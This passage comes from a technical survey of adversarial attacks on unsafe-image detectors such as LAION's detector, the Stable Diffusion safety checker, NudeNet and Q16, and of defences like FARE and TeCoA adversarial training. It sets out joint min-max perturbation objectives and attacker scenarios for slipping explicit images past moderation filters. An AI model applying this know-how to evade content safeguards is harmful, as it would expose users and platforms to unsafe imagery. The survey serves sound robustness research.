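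A better encoder-only objective could lower the 28.2% figure, because Croce and colleagues tried only one on LAION's detector. They achieved much higher accuracy on attacked unsafe pictures by combining the detector with one based on a robust encoder.

### When the whole detector is secret

A company can also keep the encoder secret. White-box results then give a limit on how bad things can get. An attacker who has the full detector can always ignore part of it, so the best attack with full knowledge is at least as successful as the best attack without it:

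robust accuracy with full knowledge ≤ robust accuracy with the encoder only ≤ robust accuracy with neither

A detector that withstands a thorough white-box attack will also withstand attackers who know less, as long as they keep to the same budget. A white-box robust accuracy of 0% means that a successful perturbation exists for every picture tested, but it doesn't measure how often an outsider would find one. The result also applies only to the detector tested, so extending it to a company's secret model means assuming that the two are similar.

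In a transfer attack, the attacker calculates a perturbation on a public model and hopes it also works on a secret one. Shi and colleagues tested this with their four guard models. Perturbations meant to make safe pictures look unsafe succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the model they were calculated on, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the other three. The researchers attribute the drop to the models' different image encoders.

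These low transfer rates are only weak evidence that secrecy protects a detector, because Shi and colleagues did not try to make their perturbations transfer. In their scenario, low transfer is an advantage, since a company attacking a competitor's guard would not want to disrupt its own.

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied transfer more thoroughly in *PubDef*, but on general image classifiers rather than safety detectors. They combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods to make 264 transfer attacks. A classifier they trained to resist such attacks correctly labelled 78.6% of ordinary photographs and 63.0% under the most successful attack. White-box PGD reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained this way to 0%. A model can therefore fail completely in a white-box test and still resist many attacks from outsiders.

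That resistance came from the special training, since an undefended classifier scored 0% in the same transfer test. The public models included a ResNet-50, the same network design the researchers used for these photographs, so the attacker may have had a near copy of the target. An attacker could have the same advantage against a company whose secret detector is a lightly modified public model.

An attacker can also submit many versions of a picture and learn from the detector's responses. In a test on small pictures, Sitawarin and colleagues used a method that needs the model's confidence scores but no gradients. It cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 36.6% with up to 100 queries and to 0.2% with up to 1,000. Adding a little random noise to every input kept accuracy at 53.2% after 1,000 queries, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 92.0%. A service can also return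 a verdict without a score, limit the number of queries and look for suspicious series of similar pictures.

The white-box assumption is realistic for the Stable Diffusion checker, NudeNet and LAION's detector because anyone can download them. Sitawarin and colleagues consider it unrealistic for many systems because attackers would rarely have the knowledge it assumes, which is a reasonable objection for a model that stays on a company's servers. They also point out that attackers can extract a model's weights from software that a company distributes to its users. According to *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), researchers know much less about the robustness of commercial moderation systems than about that of traditional image classifiers.

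### Four situations with different control over the image

Even complete knowledge of a detector is useful only to someone who can change the picture it examines.

| Situation | Access to the detector | Control over the pixels | Does a perturbation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset filtered with an open detector | Full | Full, before download and resizing | Yes |
| Upload screened by an open detector | Full | Full, before the site processes the file | Yes |
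| Hosted generator that checks its own output | Full or none, depending on the service | Only indirect, through the user's inputs | Not directly |
| Generator on the user's computer | Full | Full | No, because the user can remove the checker |

### Filtering a dataset: the LAION-5B revision

LAION-5B is a list of links and captions, and people who train models on it download the images themselves. Whoever runs a linked website controls the images they download and can calculate in advance how an open detector will score them.

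LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 because of the links to child sexual abuse material and released a revised version the following August. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes two editions. For the stricter one, LAION removed every picture its detector scored above 0.45, which came to 176 million pictures, or 3.044% of the original. For the other, it removed 65 million pictures that scored above 0.95 and also had suspicious words in their accompanying text. The 176 million are mostly ordinary sexual content. LAION separately removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse material by matching fingerprints.

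The threshold affects how far an attack has to move a score. On the log-odds scale, a score of 0.99 is about 4.60, 0.95 is 2.94 and 0.45 is −0.20. A picture that starts at 0.99 therefore has to drop by about 1.65 to pass the looser threshold of 0.95 and by 4.80 to pass the stricter threshold of 0.45, nearly three times as far. This difference would matter against a weak attack, but probably not against the white-box attack by Croce and colleagues, which made the detector mislabel every picture.

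A perturbation made today could not have affected this revision, because LAION added no new links and all the old ones come from web data collected up to September 2022. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that outsiders could replace pictures after a dataset's publication. For $60, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier dataset, or about 40,000 pictures. In response, LAION calculated a hash for each picture in early 2023. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes, so anyone who compares hashes when downloading will notice a replacement. Carlini and colleagues warn that the comparison also rejects harmless changes such as resizing.

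Hashes do not protect against a picture that someone perturbed before the first screening, because they only show that the file has not changed since the detector wrongly passed it. The main risk is therefore to future datasets, as Croce and colleagues suggest. But the compilers of those datasets can screen the same pictures again with a newer detector, and an attacker must choose the pixels without knowing what that detector will be.

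### Screening uploads

An attacker controls every pixel in the uploaded file but not what the site does to it afterwards. Resizing and compression can weaken a perturbation, though most attacks survived JPEG compression in the tests on guard models. Even after a picture passes the detector, users can report it, and moderators can remove it or suspend the account.

Limits on repeated uploads protect a secret detector much better than an open one. Attackers who cannot see the detector have to learn from the site's decisions, and every failed upload gives the site a chance to notice them. If the site uses an open detector without changes, an attacker can do all the testing on a private copy, and the site may receive only the final image. A private classifier on a public encoder falls between these two cases.

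### Checking a generator's output

A hosted generator checks each image before the user can access it, so the user cannot add a perturbation in time to affect the check.

In the earlier notation, someone attacking an upload filter can choose any x + δ within the budget. The user of a hosted generator receives G(p, r), where G is the generator, p is the user's input and r is the random noise from which generation starts. The user can change p, but generally can't use it to make small, precise changes to individual output pixels. A robust accuracy of 0% against direct pixel changes is therefore weak evidence of how often a hosted generator's checker fails in practice.

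Indirect control of the image being checked can be enough for an attack. *Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that evade output checkers through a generator's input image.

The checker's ordinary mistakes also matter more here, since a user can request many pictures. If a checker missed 20% of unsafe pictures and its mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe pictures would get through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The mistakes are probably related, though, because pictures from the same request tend to look alike. A provider would still need to reduce the miss rate even if its checker were perfectly robust to perturbations.

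A user who runs an image generator on their own computer controls both the generator and the checker. Someone who wants the blocked pictures can run the generator without the checker, so they don't need to calculate a perturbation, and a more robust checker wouldn't stop them. The checker is still useful for people who leave it on to avoid seeing explicit pictures by accident.

If the user then posts a picture from that computer, a website's detector may check it. The user can change the pixels freely before uploading, so this detector's robustness to small perturbations does matter.

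## Attacks on several detectors at once

A picture is harder to hide from several detectors than from one if it is flagged whenever any of them flags it. Researchers already apply this rule with Q16 and NudeNet. Because all the detectors examine the same pixels, the attacker needs one perturbation that fools every detector, and the limit on its size does not increase as detectors are added.

### The joint objective

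Suppose there are k detectors, and detector j flags a picture if its score sⱼ exceeds its threshold tⱼ. The amount by which the score exceeds the threshold is the detector's margin. The combination flags a picture if the largest margin is positive, so the joint attack solves:

minimize maxⱼ [sⱼ(x + δ) − tⱼ] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The attack succeeds if it lowers the largest margin to zero or below. The objective for the Stable Diffusion checker's 17 concepts has the same form, but those concepts share one encoder, so the attack only has to move one embedding. Separate detectors may use separate networks that respond to different features of the image.

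A simpler objective is the sum of the margins:

minimize Σⱼ [sⱼ(x + δ) − tⱼ]

When an attack minimizes the sum of the detectors' scores, a large drop in one score can make up for a small drop in another. But the combined detectors still flag the picture if any one margin is positive.

The detectors' scales also matter, since a margin might be 0.05 for a detector that uses cosine similarity and 3 for one that uses log-odds. Dividing a detector's margins by a positive number does not change which pictures it flags, but it can change which detector has the largest margin, and so which one the search works on next. If the scales are badly matched, the search may make too little progress on one detector, and the combination will look more robust than it is.

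### Two detectors and three pixels

In a simple example, two detectors have linear scores and a picture has three pixel values, each of which may change by at most ε = 1. The example ignores the limits on valid pixel values. The gradients are g₁ = (3, 1, −1) and g₂ = (−1, 3, −1). Both have an L1 norm of 5, so an attack on either detector alone can lower that detector's score by up to 5.

The gradients agree in sign at the second and third pixels. Lowering the second by 1 and raising the third by 1 reduces the first score by 2 and the second score by 4. The gradients have opposite signs at the first pixel, so lowering it by a reduces the first score by a further 3a but raises the second by a. The total drops are then 2 + 3a and 4 − a. Both equal 3.5 at a = 0.5, and any other value of a makes one of them smaller.

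| Perturbation | Chosen to lower | Drop in score 1 | Drop in score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, +1) | Score 1, or the sum | 5 | 3 |
| (+1, −1, +1) | Score 2 | −1 | 5 |
| (−0.5, −1, +1) | Both scores equally | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If each score must fall by 4 to reach its threshold, the attacker can fool either detector but not both. Fooling one detector takes an ε of 4/5 = 0.8, and fooling both takes 4/3.5 ≈ 1.14. Adding the second detector therefore raises the budget the attacker needs by 43%, but an attacker with that budget can still fool both.

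Now suppose each score must fall by only 3.2. Minimizing the sum fails because it lowers the second score by 3, while minimizing the largest margin succeeds because it lowers both by 3.5. A researcher who tested the two detectors only by minimizing the sum would wrongly conclude that they could withstand the attack.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a joint attack will fail. In the second row of the table, the best perturbation for detector 2 does not transfer to detector 1 because it raises that detector's score, but another perturbation lowers both scores.

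For linear scores, the largest drop that an attack can achieve on all detectors at once has a compact formula:

largest joint drop = ε · min_w ‖w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_k g_k‖₁

The weights w are nonnegative and sum to 1. In the example, the minimum is at w = (1/4, 3/4), where the weighted gradient is (0, 2.5, −1) and its L1 norm is 3.5. The second detector gets three times the weight of the first because its score is harder to lower when both must fall together. The sum objective weights the two detectors equally.

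*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) reports joint attacks on four classifiers of handwritten digits. When the attack objective weighted the classifiers equally, 48.17% of the attacks fooled all four. The figure rose to 90.16% when the search adjusted the weights to concentrate on whichever classifier was hardest to fool. Testing only with equal weights would therefore have overstated the classifiers' resistance to joint attacks.

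### When another detector adds little

A second detector adds no protection if it has the same gradient as the first and its score has to fall by the same amount, because any small change that fools one then fools the other. If the gradients are exactly opposite, no small change lowers both scores, but this is unlikely for two useful detectors of the same content because they have to agree on most ordinary pictures.

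Unrelated gradients fall between these extremes. In the earlier toy detector with 150,528 inputs, every gradient entry was 0.0001 or −0.0001, and a budget of 0.01 lowered the score by 0.15. If a second such detector has gradient signs unrelated to the first one's, the two gradients agree at about half of the inputs, where the same change lowers both scores. At the other half, any change that lowers one score raises the other by the same amount. The joint attack can therefore lower both scores by about 0.075, half as much as the attack on one detector.

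The joint drop, the amount by which an attack can lower all the scores at once, shrinks slowly as detectors are added. For k unrelated detectors of this kind, it is roughly 0.8/√k of the drop for a single detector, or about a quarter for ten detectors. If each score must fall by 0.05, the attack needs an ε of about 0.0033 against one detector, 0.0067 against two and 0.0135 against ten. The last figure is less than half of the 8/255 budget that Croce and colleagues used. Real scores are not linear, so these numbers only illustrate how changing many pixels can lower many detectors' scores at once.

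Real detectors may also be related. The Stable Diffusion checker and LAION's detector both use CLIP ViT-L/14, so a perturbation that moves an image's embedding among those of safe images is likely to lower both scores. Attacking either of them together with NudeNet should create more conflict between gradients, because NudeNet uses a different network and was trained differently.

A second detector can also add little protection if it is much weaker than the first. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors that look for signs of an adversarial perturbation rather than unsafe content. Perturbations made to fool either of the two stronger detectors also fooled the weakest one 92% to 96% of the time, while those made to fool the weakest fooled the stronger ones only 18% to 21% of the time.

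Q16 and NudeNet are often used together, but they mostly detect different kinds of content. In the classification by Qu and colleagues, NudeNet covers only sexual content, and Q16 covers categories such as violence and hate but not sexual content. The pair reached an F1 of 0.665 across the categories that at least one of them covers. Using both screens for more kinds of content than using either alone, but it rarely gives a picture two independent checks. An attacker with a sexual picture mainly has to fool NudeNet, and has to fool Q16 only if it also happens to flag that picture.

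### Joining encoders: the DreamSim ensemble

Developers can also combine networks' embeddings rather than their final decisions. DreamSim, a measure of how similar two pictures look to people, has an ensemble version that joins the embeddings from three image encoders into one list. Two of the encoders are versions of CLIP, and the third is DINO, which was trained on pictures without captions. The developers then fine-tuned the ensemble on human judgements of similarity.

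Croce and colleagues used the ensemble in their detector that gives a picture the label of the most similar stored example. This detector correctly labelled 95.6% of unsafe pictures without an attack and 5.4% after an attack with a budget of 8/255. It labelled 84.0% of the attacked pictures safe and 10.6% suggestive. A service that also blocked suggestive pictures would have caught 16.0% of the attacked pictures.

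The ensemble was less robust than a detector that used only one of its three types of encoder, a version of DINO that DreamSim's developers had fine-tuned separately. Under the same kind of attack, that detector still labelled 19.6% of unsafe pictures correctly.

This is possible because the ensemble combines the encoders' similarities instead of following the flag-if-any rule. If the three embeddings have equal norm, the cosine similarity between two joined lists is the average of the three separate similarities. Suppose a picture is initially more similar to a stored unsafe example than to a stored safe one, by 0.2 for each encoder. An attack changes this difference to −0.3 for two encoders and leaves it at 0.2 for the third. The average is then about −0.13, so the ensemble matches the picture to the safe example. Three separate detectors under the flag-if-any rule would still have flagged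 it, because the third encoder's result is unchanged.

The DreamSim result is therefore evidence against relying on the number of encoders, but it does not measure how well the flag-if-any rule works.

### LAION's detector with a robust encoder

Croce and colleagues tested the same rule, which labels a picture unsafe if either detector does, on a different pair. One was LAION's detector. The other compared pictures with stored examples using a robust CLIP encoder, retrained so that small perturbations change its embeddings only slightly. The table gives the share of pictures labelled correctly. The attacks had a budget of 8/255.

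| Detector | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, no attack | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| Robust encoder with stored examples | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Both, flag if either flags | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

The combination caught 91.0% of attacked unsafe pictures, more than either detector alone. The price was a larger number of false alarms in ordinary use, since accuracy on unattacked safe pictures fell to 89.6%. (This figure is slightly too low to fit the others. The two detectors separately flagged 1.8% and 7.8% of safe pictures, so together they can have flagged at most 9.6%, which would leave at least 90.4%. The combined test may have used slightly different pictures or rules.)

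Croce and colleagues attacked the two detectors separately, with the full budget each time, rather than searching for one perturbation that fools both. They counted an unsafe picture as caught if at least one detector still flagged it after the attack made for that detector.

If both searches were perfect, this method would give a lower bound on the combination's robust accuracy. When no perturbation within the budget fools the robust-encoder detector, no joint perturbation can fool the pair, because it would have to fool that detector too. When separate perturbations fool each detector, a joint one may or may not exist. In the three-pixel example with a required drop of 4, it did not. Counting every such picture as missed can therefore only make the combination look worse than it is. In general:

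robust accuracy of the combination ≥ share of pictures that at least one detector withstands ≥ highest robust accuracy of any one detector

The argument fails if a search misses perturbations that work. A picture that seems to withstand the attack on one detector may then be vulnerable, and the supposed lower bound is too high.

That problem affects the 91.0%, which assumes a grey-box attacker who has LAION's encoder but not its classifier. The attack on the robust-encoder detector succeeded on 172 of 1,000 unsafe pictures. The attack on LAION's detector failed on 82 of those 172, so the combination missed 90. But the classifier is public, and the white-box attack by Croce and colleagues left LAION's detector with no correct labels. An attacker with the classifier can also fool it on those 82 pictures, so the lower bound falls to 82.8%, the same as for the robust-encoder detector alone.

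Even the 82.8% figure depends on what the attacker knows. The attack on the robust-encoder detector was also grey-box, since it used the encoder but not the stored examples. An attacker who had those examples could target the decision rule more directly. The figure is a reasonable lower bound only if the examples stay secret and the attack was close to the best available without them.

The combination's robust accuracy may be higher than the lower bound of 82.8%, because an attacker has to fool both detectors with a single perturbation. A joint white-box attack would help show how much higher. Any picture it hid would be proven vulnerable, so its results would give an upper bound on robust accuracy.

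### Why false alarms become easier to cause

For someone who wants the combination to flag a safe picture, the rule works the other way round. Raising one detector's score above its threshold is enough, and the attacker can choose whichever detector is easier to fool. The attack maximizes the largest margin:

maximize maxⱼ [sⱼ(x + δ) − tⱼ]

A safe picture passes only if every detector still classifies it as safe under attack, so the combined robust accuracy on safe pictures can't exceed that of the weakest detector. In the test by Croce and colleagues, 13.1% of attacked safe pictures passed LAION's detector and 56.4% passed the robust-encoder detector, but only 9.3% passed both.

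Separate attacks are enough to measure false alarms on safe pictures, because no perturbation has to fool two detectors at once. Perfect searches would give the exact robust accuracy on these pictures. With imperfect searches, the 9.3% is an upper bound, since a better attack could only cause more false alarms. The white-box attack on LAION's detector also mislabelled every safe picture, so robust accuracy drops from 9.3% to 0% against an attacker who has the classifier.

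LAION's detector is a questionable addition where deliberate false alarms are a concern. Against an attacker who has its classifier, it does not raise the lower bound for unsafe pictures above 82.8%, and it reduces accuracy on attacked safe pictures from 56.4% to zero. Its clearest benefit is on ordinary unsafe pictures, where it cuts misses from 16 to 2 per 1,000.

Croce and colleagues consider the extra false alarms acceptable for cleaning a dataset, because unsafe pictures that remain could do more harm than losing some safe ones. This is reasonable when billions of other pictures are available, but less convincing for a website, where each false alarm blocks somebody's upload.

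Changing the rule only moves the weakness. If a service flags a picture only when both detectors flag it, an attacker has to fool both to cause a false alarm but just one to hide an unsafe picture. With LAION's detector in the pair, a white-box attacker could then hide every unsafe picture in the test. Under a majority vote among three detectors, the attacker has to fool two of them to do either.

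### Few measurements of joint attacks

Few published experiments test attacks on several unsafe-image detectors at once. Qu and colleagues tested the robustness of each detector separately, although they describe combining detectors as common practice. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) includes a case study in which two commercial detectors no longer flagged an explicit picture after it was perturbed, but one case does not establish a failure rate.

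In separate attacks with a budget of 0.01, PGD fooled Q16 and NudeNet on almost every picture, but these results don't show how often a single perturbation would fool both. A joint attack would probably succeed often if fooling each detector takes far less than 0.01 on most pictures, and less often if it takes nearly the full budget. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each detector would help to show which is the case.

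Experiments on other kinds of models suggest that combining ordinary detectors gives limited protection. He and colleagues tested the three perturbation detectors on small photographs from a standard dataset, using the maximum of the detectors' scores, as in the joint objective above. Fooling an unprotected image classifier took an average L2 change of 0.11, while fooling the classifier and all three detectors together took 0.18, about 60% more. The researchers describe the larger change as still imperceptible. They also attacked a system for handwritten digits that combines one general classifier with specialists for particular groups of digits. They made the general classifier and every relevant specialist agree on a wrong digit for all the test images, with an L2 change 81% larger than for a single classifier.

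More recent research on detectors that tell AI-generated pictures from real ones also provides evidence on whether keeping a detector secret would help. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) reports attacks calculated on all but one of a group of detectors and then tested on the one left out. The results are given as AUROC, which measures how reliably a detector ranks generated pictures above real ones, with 100 for a perfect detector and 50 for guessing. Perturbations calculated on a single detector reduced the average AUROC of the others to 48.8. Those calculated on all the detectors except the one being tested reduced the average to 14.0, so the detectors mostly ranked real pictures above generated ones. The detector that held up best scored 50.3, about the same as guessing.

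A perturbation that fools several known detectors may therefore also fool one the attacker has never seen. This is more likely when the detectors are similar. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for the same kind of detector, perturbations calculated on one detector transferred mainly to others with a related network design. A service that adds a private detector to public ones would therefore be better protected by a different type of network than by another variant of CLIP.

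Besides differences between networks, training them together may also offer protection. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) found that groups of image classifiers were not very robust by themselves but became more robust when the researchers trained the whole group on adversarial examples as if it were a single model.

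## Training detectors to resist perturbations

Developers can also train a single network on adversarial examples. In a CLIP-based detector, the image encoder is the obvious part to retrain, because pixel changes affect the decision only through the embedding it produces.

### Adversarial training as a two-level problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each picture:

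minimize over θ: Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), where each maximum is over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ is its correct label and L is the loss. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training. In practice, the developer runs a few PGD steps against the current weights, updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures, and repeats both steps on the next pictures. Adding a fixed set of perturbed pictures to the training data is a weaker method, because the network can learn to handle those perturbations and remain vulnerable to new ones.

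For a linear detector with weights w, FGSM finds the worst allowed perturbation exactly, which lowers the correct label's margin f by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore increases f − ε‖w‖₁, which penalizes detectors that add up many weak signals.

Suppose one input differs by 0.6 between safe and unsafe pictures, while 1,000 other inputs differ by only 0.01 each. A detector that adds up the 1,000 weak inputs separates the two classes by 10, while one that uses only the strong input separates them by 0.6. If an attack can change each input by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, it can move the first detector's score by 31 in either direction, far more than the gap of 10. It can move the second detector's score by only 0.031, which leaves a gap of about 0.54 even if pictures from both classes are attacked.

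A deep network has no such formula, so training uses PGD to find a perturbation that causes high loss, though it may not be the worst one. Low loss during training therefore doesn't prove that the detector is robust.

### TeCoA: training with class labels

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, was the first widely used version for CLIP. *Robust CLIP* by Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describes it as adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class k, the text encoder ψ embeds a sentence tₖ such as "A photo of a dog". With fₖ(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)) and y for the correct class, the loss is:

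L_TeCoA = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( e^{f_y(x+δ)} / Σₖ e^{fₖ(x+δ)} )

The loss is low if the perturbed picture is still closer to its own label than to the other 999. Training changes only the image encoder. The objective includes the texts because, according to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training breaks the match between CLIP's picture and text embeddings, so CLIP can no longer classify pictures from written labels.

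Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the objective includes only the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so training can distort a picture's similarity to any other text. This includes the phrases about sex and nudity in the Stable Diffusion checker.

Cosine similarity does not depend on an embedding's length, so training can also change that length by any amount. This does not affect a checker that uses only cosine similarity, but a model that takes the unscaled embedding as input may stop working properly.

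### FARE: staying close to the original embeddings

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) to avoid both problems. It uses a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, as the reference:

L_FARE = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_orig(x)‖²

The attack looks for the perturbation δ that puts the new encoder's embedding of the perturbed picture as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. Training then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. Since δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation, a low loss also means that the new encoder gives nearly the original embedding for an unaltered picture. If the largest distance for a picture is d, its clean embedding has moved by at most d, and a perturbation can move the new embedding by at most 2d.

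This is useful for existing detectors because their other parts, such as the Stable Diffusion checker's thresholds and LAION's classifier, depend on the original embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues proved how far a change in the embedding can shift its similarity to any text t. With u for the original embedding and v for the new one:

|cos(v, ψ(t)) − cos(u, ψ(t))| ≤ 2‖v − u‖ / max(‖u‖, ‖v‖)

If two embeddings u and v both have length 10 and are 0.1 apart, their similarities to any concept differ by at most 0.02. The inequality holds for any two embeddings, so u can be the embedding of the original picture and v that of a perturbed copy. If no allowed perturbation moves v more than 0.2 from u, a picture with a similarity of 0.25 to a concept stays at 0.21 or above, and a detector with a threshold of 0.20 still flags it. TeCoA does not limit the distance between u and v.

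FARE needs no labels or text, so a developer could train on any collection of images. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two passes over ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per update, and estimated that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training.

They tested the replacement in LLaVA, whose image encoder is also CLIP ViT-L/14, without retraining the rest of the model. With the original encoder, LLaVA's average score over two captioning and two question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 1.0 under an attack at 4/255. With encoders trained at 4/255, it fell from 65.0 to 26.3 for FARE and from 55.2 to 24.0 for TeCoA. With FARE trained at 2/255, it fell from 71.1 to 20.1, so training against smaller perturbations preserved more ordinary performance but gave less robustness.

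The same replacement should be possible in LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion checker, but Croce and colleagues left LAION's detector on its original encoder and built a separate detector around a FARE encoder. A developer who replaced the encoder would have to recheck the thresholds. The checker's 17 thresholds span only 0.04, so a shift of 0.02 in similarity could change many decisions.

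### The retrieval experiment

The separate detector described earlier gives a picture the label (safe, suggestive or pornographic) of the most similar of 1,500 stored pictures. The attacker again has access to the encoder but not the stored pictures, and has a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Croce and colleagues ran this test with several encoders and similarity measures. The three CLIP encoders in the table all use ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network design. R-LPIPS and LipSim are the older robust similarity measures. A label counts as correct only if it is "pornographic" for an unsafe picture or "safe" for a safe one.

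| Encoder or measure | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, no attack | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6% | 35.2% | 40.2% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 65.8% | 26.2% | 69.2% | 35.0% |

Retraining with FARE raised accuracy on attacked unsafe pictures from 4.2% to 75.0% and barely reduced accuracy on unaltered ones. The same encoder scored higher, at 82.8%, in the comparison with LAION's detector because that test left out the suggestive class. The researchers trained the encoder with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and it kept most of its accuracy at twice that budget, 8/255.

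R-LPIPS and LipSim did worse even without an attack. Croce and colleagues suggest this may be because the two measures use simpler networks. A similarity measure that resists attacks but misses more than a third of unaltered unsafe pictures is of little use to a moderator.

Whether FARE or TeCoA works better depends on what a service blocks. Under attack, the FARE detector labelled 18.6% of unsafe pictures safe and 6.4% suggestive, while the TeCoA detector labelled 8.2% safe and 21.4% suggestive. A service that blocks both unsafe and suggestive pictures would catch 81.4% of the attacked pictures with FARE and 91.8% with TeCoA. However, the same service would also block 25.8% of ordinary safe pictures with TeCoA, compared with 11.4% with FARE.

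TeCoA was also much less consistent across network designs. With ViT-B/16, a transformer network, the TeCoA detector recognised only 32.2% of unsafe pictures without an attack. The FARE detector with the same network recognised 94.8% without an attack and 74.4% under attack. This fits the concern about TeCoA's labels, since pornography is very different from anything in ImageNet.

Croce and colleagues ran a similar test for pictures of guns, with 500 reference pictures of firearms and 500 of animals and everyday objects. At 8/255, accuracy on gun pictures fell from 99.1% to 9.9% with ordinary CLIP and from 98.0% to 92.4% with FARE. The result suggests that the protection is not specific to nudity, but the test favoured FARE because the gun pictures came from ImageNet's training set, which the researchers had also used to train the robust encoder. They may therefore have trained it on the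 same pictures they used in the test.

### How far the checks support the result

Croce and colleagues ran their longer searches against this FARE encoder, and its robust accuracy was unchanged after 1,000 steps. They also tried Square Attack, a gradient-free method that changes randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. It found no further errors with up to 5,000 queries per example. Under an L2 budget of 3, extra steps lowered robust accuracy from 66.7% to 65.6%, and Square Attack again found no further errors.

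These are good signs that the encoder's gradients are informative, but both checks used the picture-similarity task with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The retrieval test used 8/255 and a different objective. The attacker in the similarity task knew both comparison pictures and could target the decision directly, while the attacker in the retrieval test had to guess where the stored safe pictures were.

One retrieval result suggests that this guess was sometimes poor. For TeCoA with ViT-B/16, accuracy on unsafe pictures rose from 32.2% to 36.8% under attack. A thorough attack on the same pictures would not have raised it. The attack may have worked better on the FARE encoder, but an attacker who knew the stored pictures could probably push its accuracy below 75.0%. Running the 1,000-step and gradient-free checks on the retrieval task, with the stored pictures known, would show how far the accuracy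 falls.

### What the robust encoder costs

The FARE detector protects safe pictures less well than unsafe ones. Under attack, it labelled 50.6% of safe pictures correctly, 34.2% as unsafe and 15.2% as suggestive. An attacker could get about a third of safe pictures blocked, or about half if the service also blocks suggestive ones. Ordinary CLIP did far worse, labelling 1.0% correctly.

Croce and colleagues limited the reference pool to 1,500 pictures, less than 1% as many as LAION's classifier was trained on, because storing many explicit pictures on their servers would have been a problem. They expect a larger pool to improve the results, which is likely for ordinary pictures, but the effect under attack is harder to predict. More unsafe references make it harder to move an unsafe picture away from all of them, while more safe references give the attack more pictures to approach. The reference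 and test pictures also come from the same public dataset, which makes the task easier than sorting uploads from many sources.

Retraining also lowers general classification accuracy on unattacked images. Over 13 datasets, ordinary CLIP with ConvNeXt-B averaged 71.6% without an attack and 0% under an attack at 4/255. The FARE version averaged 60.2% and 28.4%, and the TeCoA version 56.2% and 31.8%. On similarity judgements, however, the FARE encoder agreed with people 90.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% for ordinary CLIP. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses patterns that small changes can reverse and leaves features closer to those that people use, such as shape.

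*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of vision-language models on natural variation in pictures, found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. Ordinary detectors already make more mistakes on unfamiliar styles such as AI-generated art, so a developer who switches to a robust encoder to stop deliberate attacks could let through more unsafe pictures that nobody has altered.

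### Newer encoders and moderation models

Later work on robust CLIP mostly tries to reduce the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses the kind of data CLIP was originally trained on. Its method, AdvFLYP, perturbs web images and trains the encoder to match them with their captions instead of ImageNet labels. A ViT-B/16 encoder trained on 100,000 image-caption pairs averaged 56.1% accuracy over 14 datasets without an attack and 33.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a perturbation limit of 1/255. That limit is an eighth of the one in the retrieval test, so these results give little indication of how AdvFLYP would perform there.

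Like FARE, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits how far an embedding may drift, but it sets the limit for each image based on how the text encoder responds nearby.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) starts with image classifiers that already had adversarial training and learns one linear conversion from their output to the embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14, so the result can be compared with CLIP's text embeddings. Classifiers with large-scale adversarial training gave the most robust results. The Stable Diffusion checker and LAION's detector use the same embeddings, so this method is another way to replace their encoder, provided the conversion is accurate enough on unsafe pictures.

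"Robust" can mean several things when applied to a moderation model, so such claims need checking. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) presents a 4-billion-parameter moderation model from Google and describes its training data as adversarial. The term there refers to difficult images that a generator produced for training, not to images with small gradient-based changes. Training on these images can improve accuracy on hard cases without making the model resistant to PGD.

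*Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (2025) comes closer to adversarial training. Its dataset of over a million text-image pairs includes some that the researchers perturbed. But these perturbations were prepared in advance, and a new attack can target the finished model. Measuring what the training achieved would require running a new white-box attack on that model.

### Certified robustness

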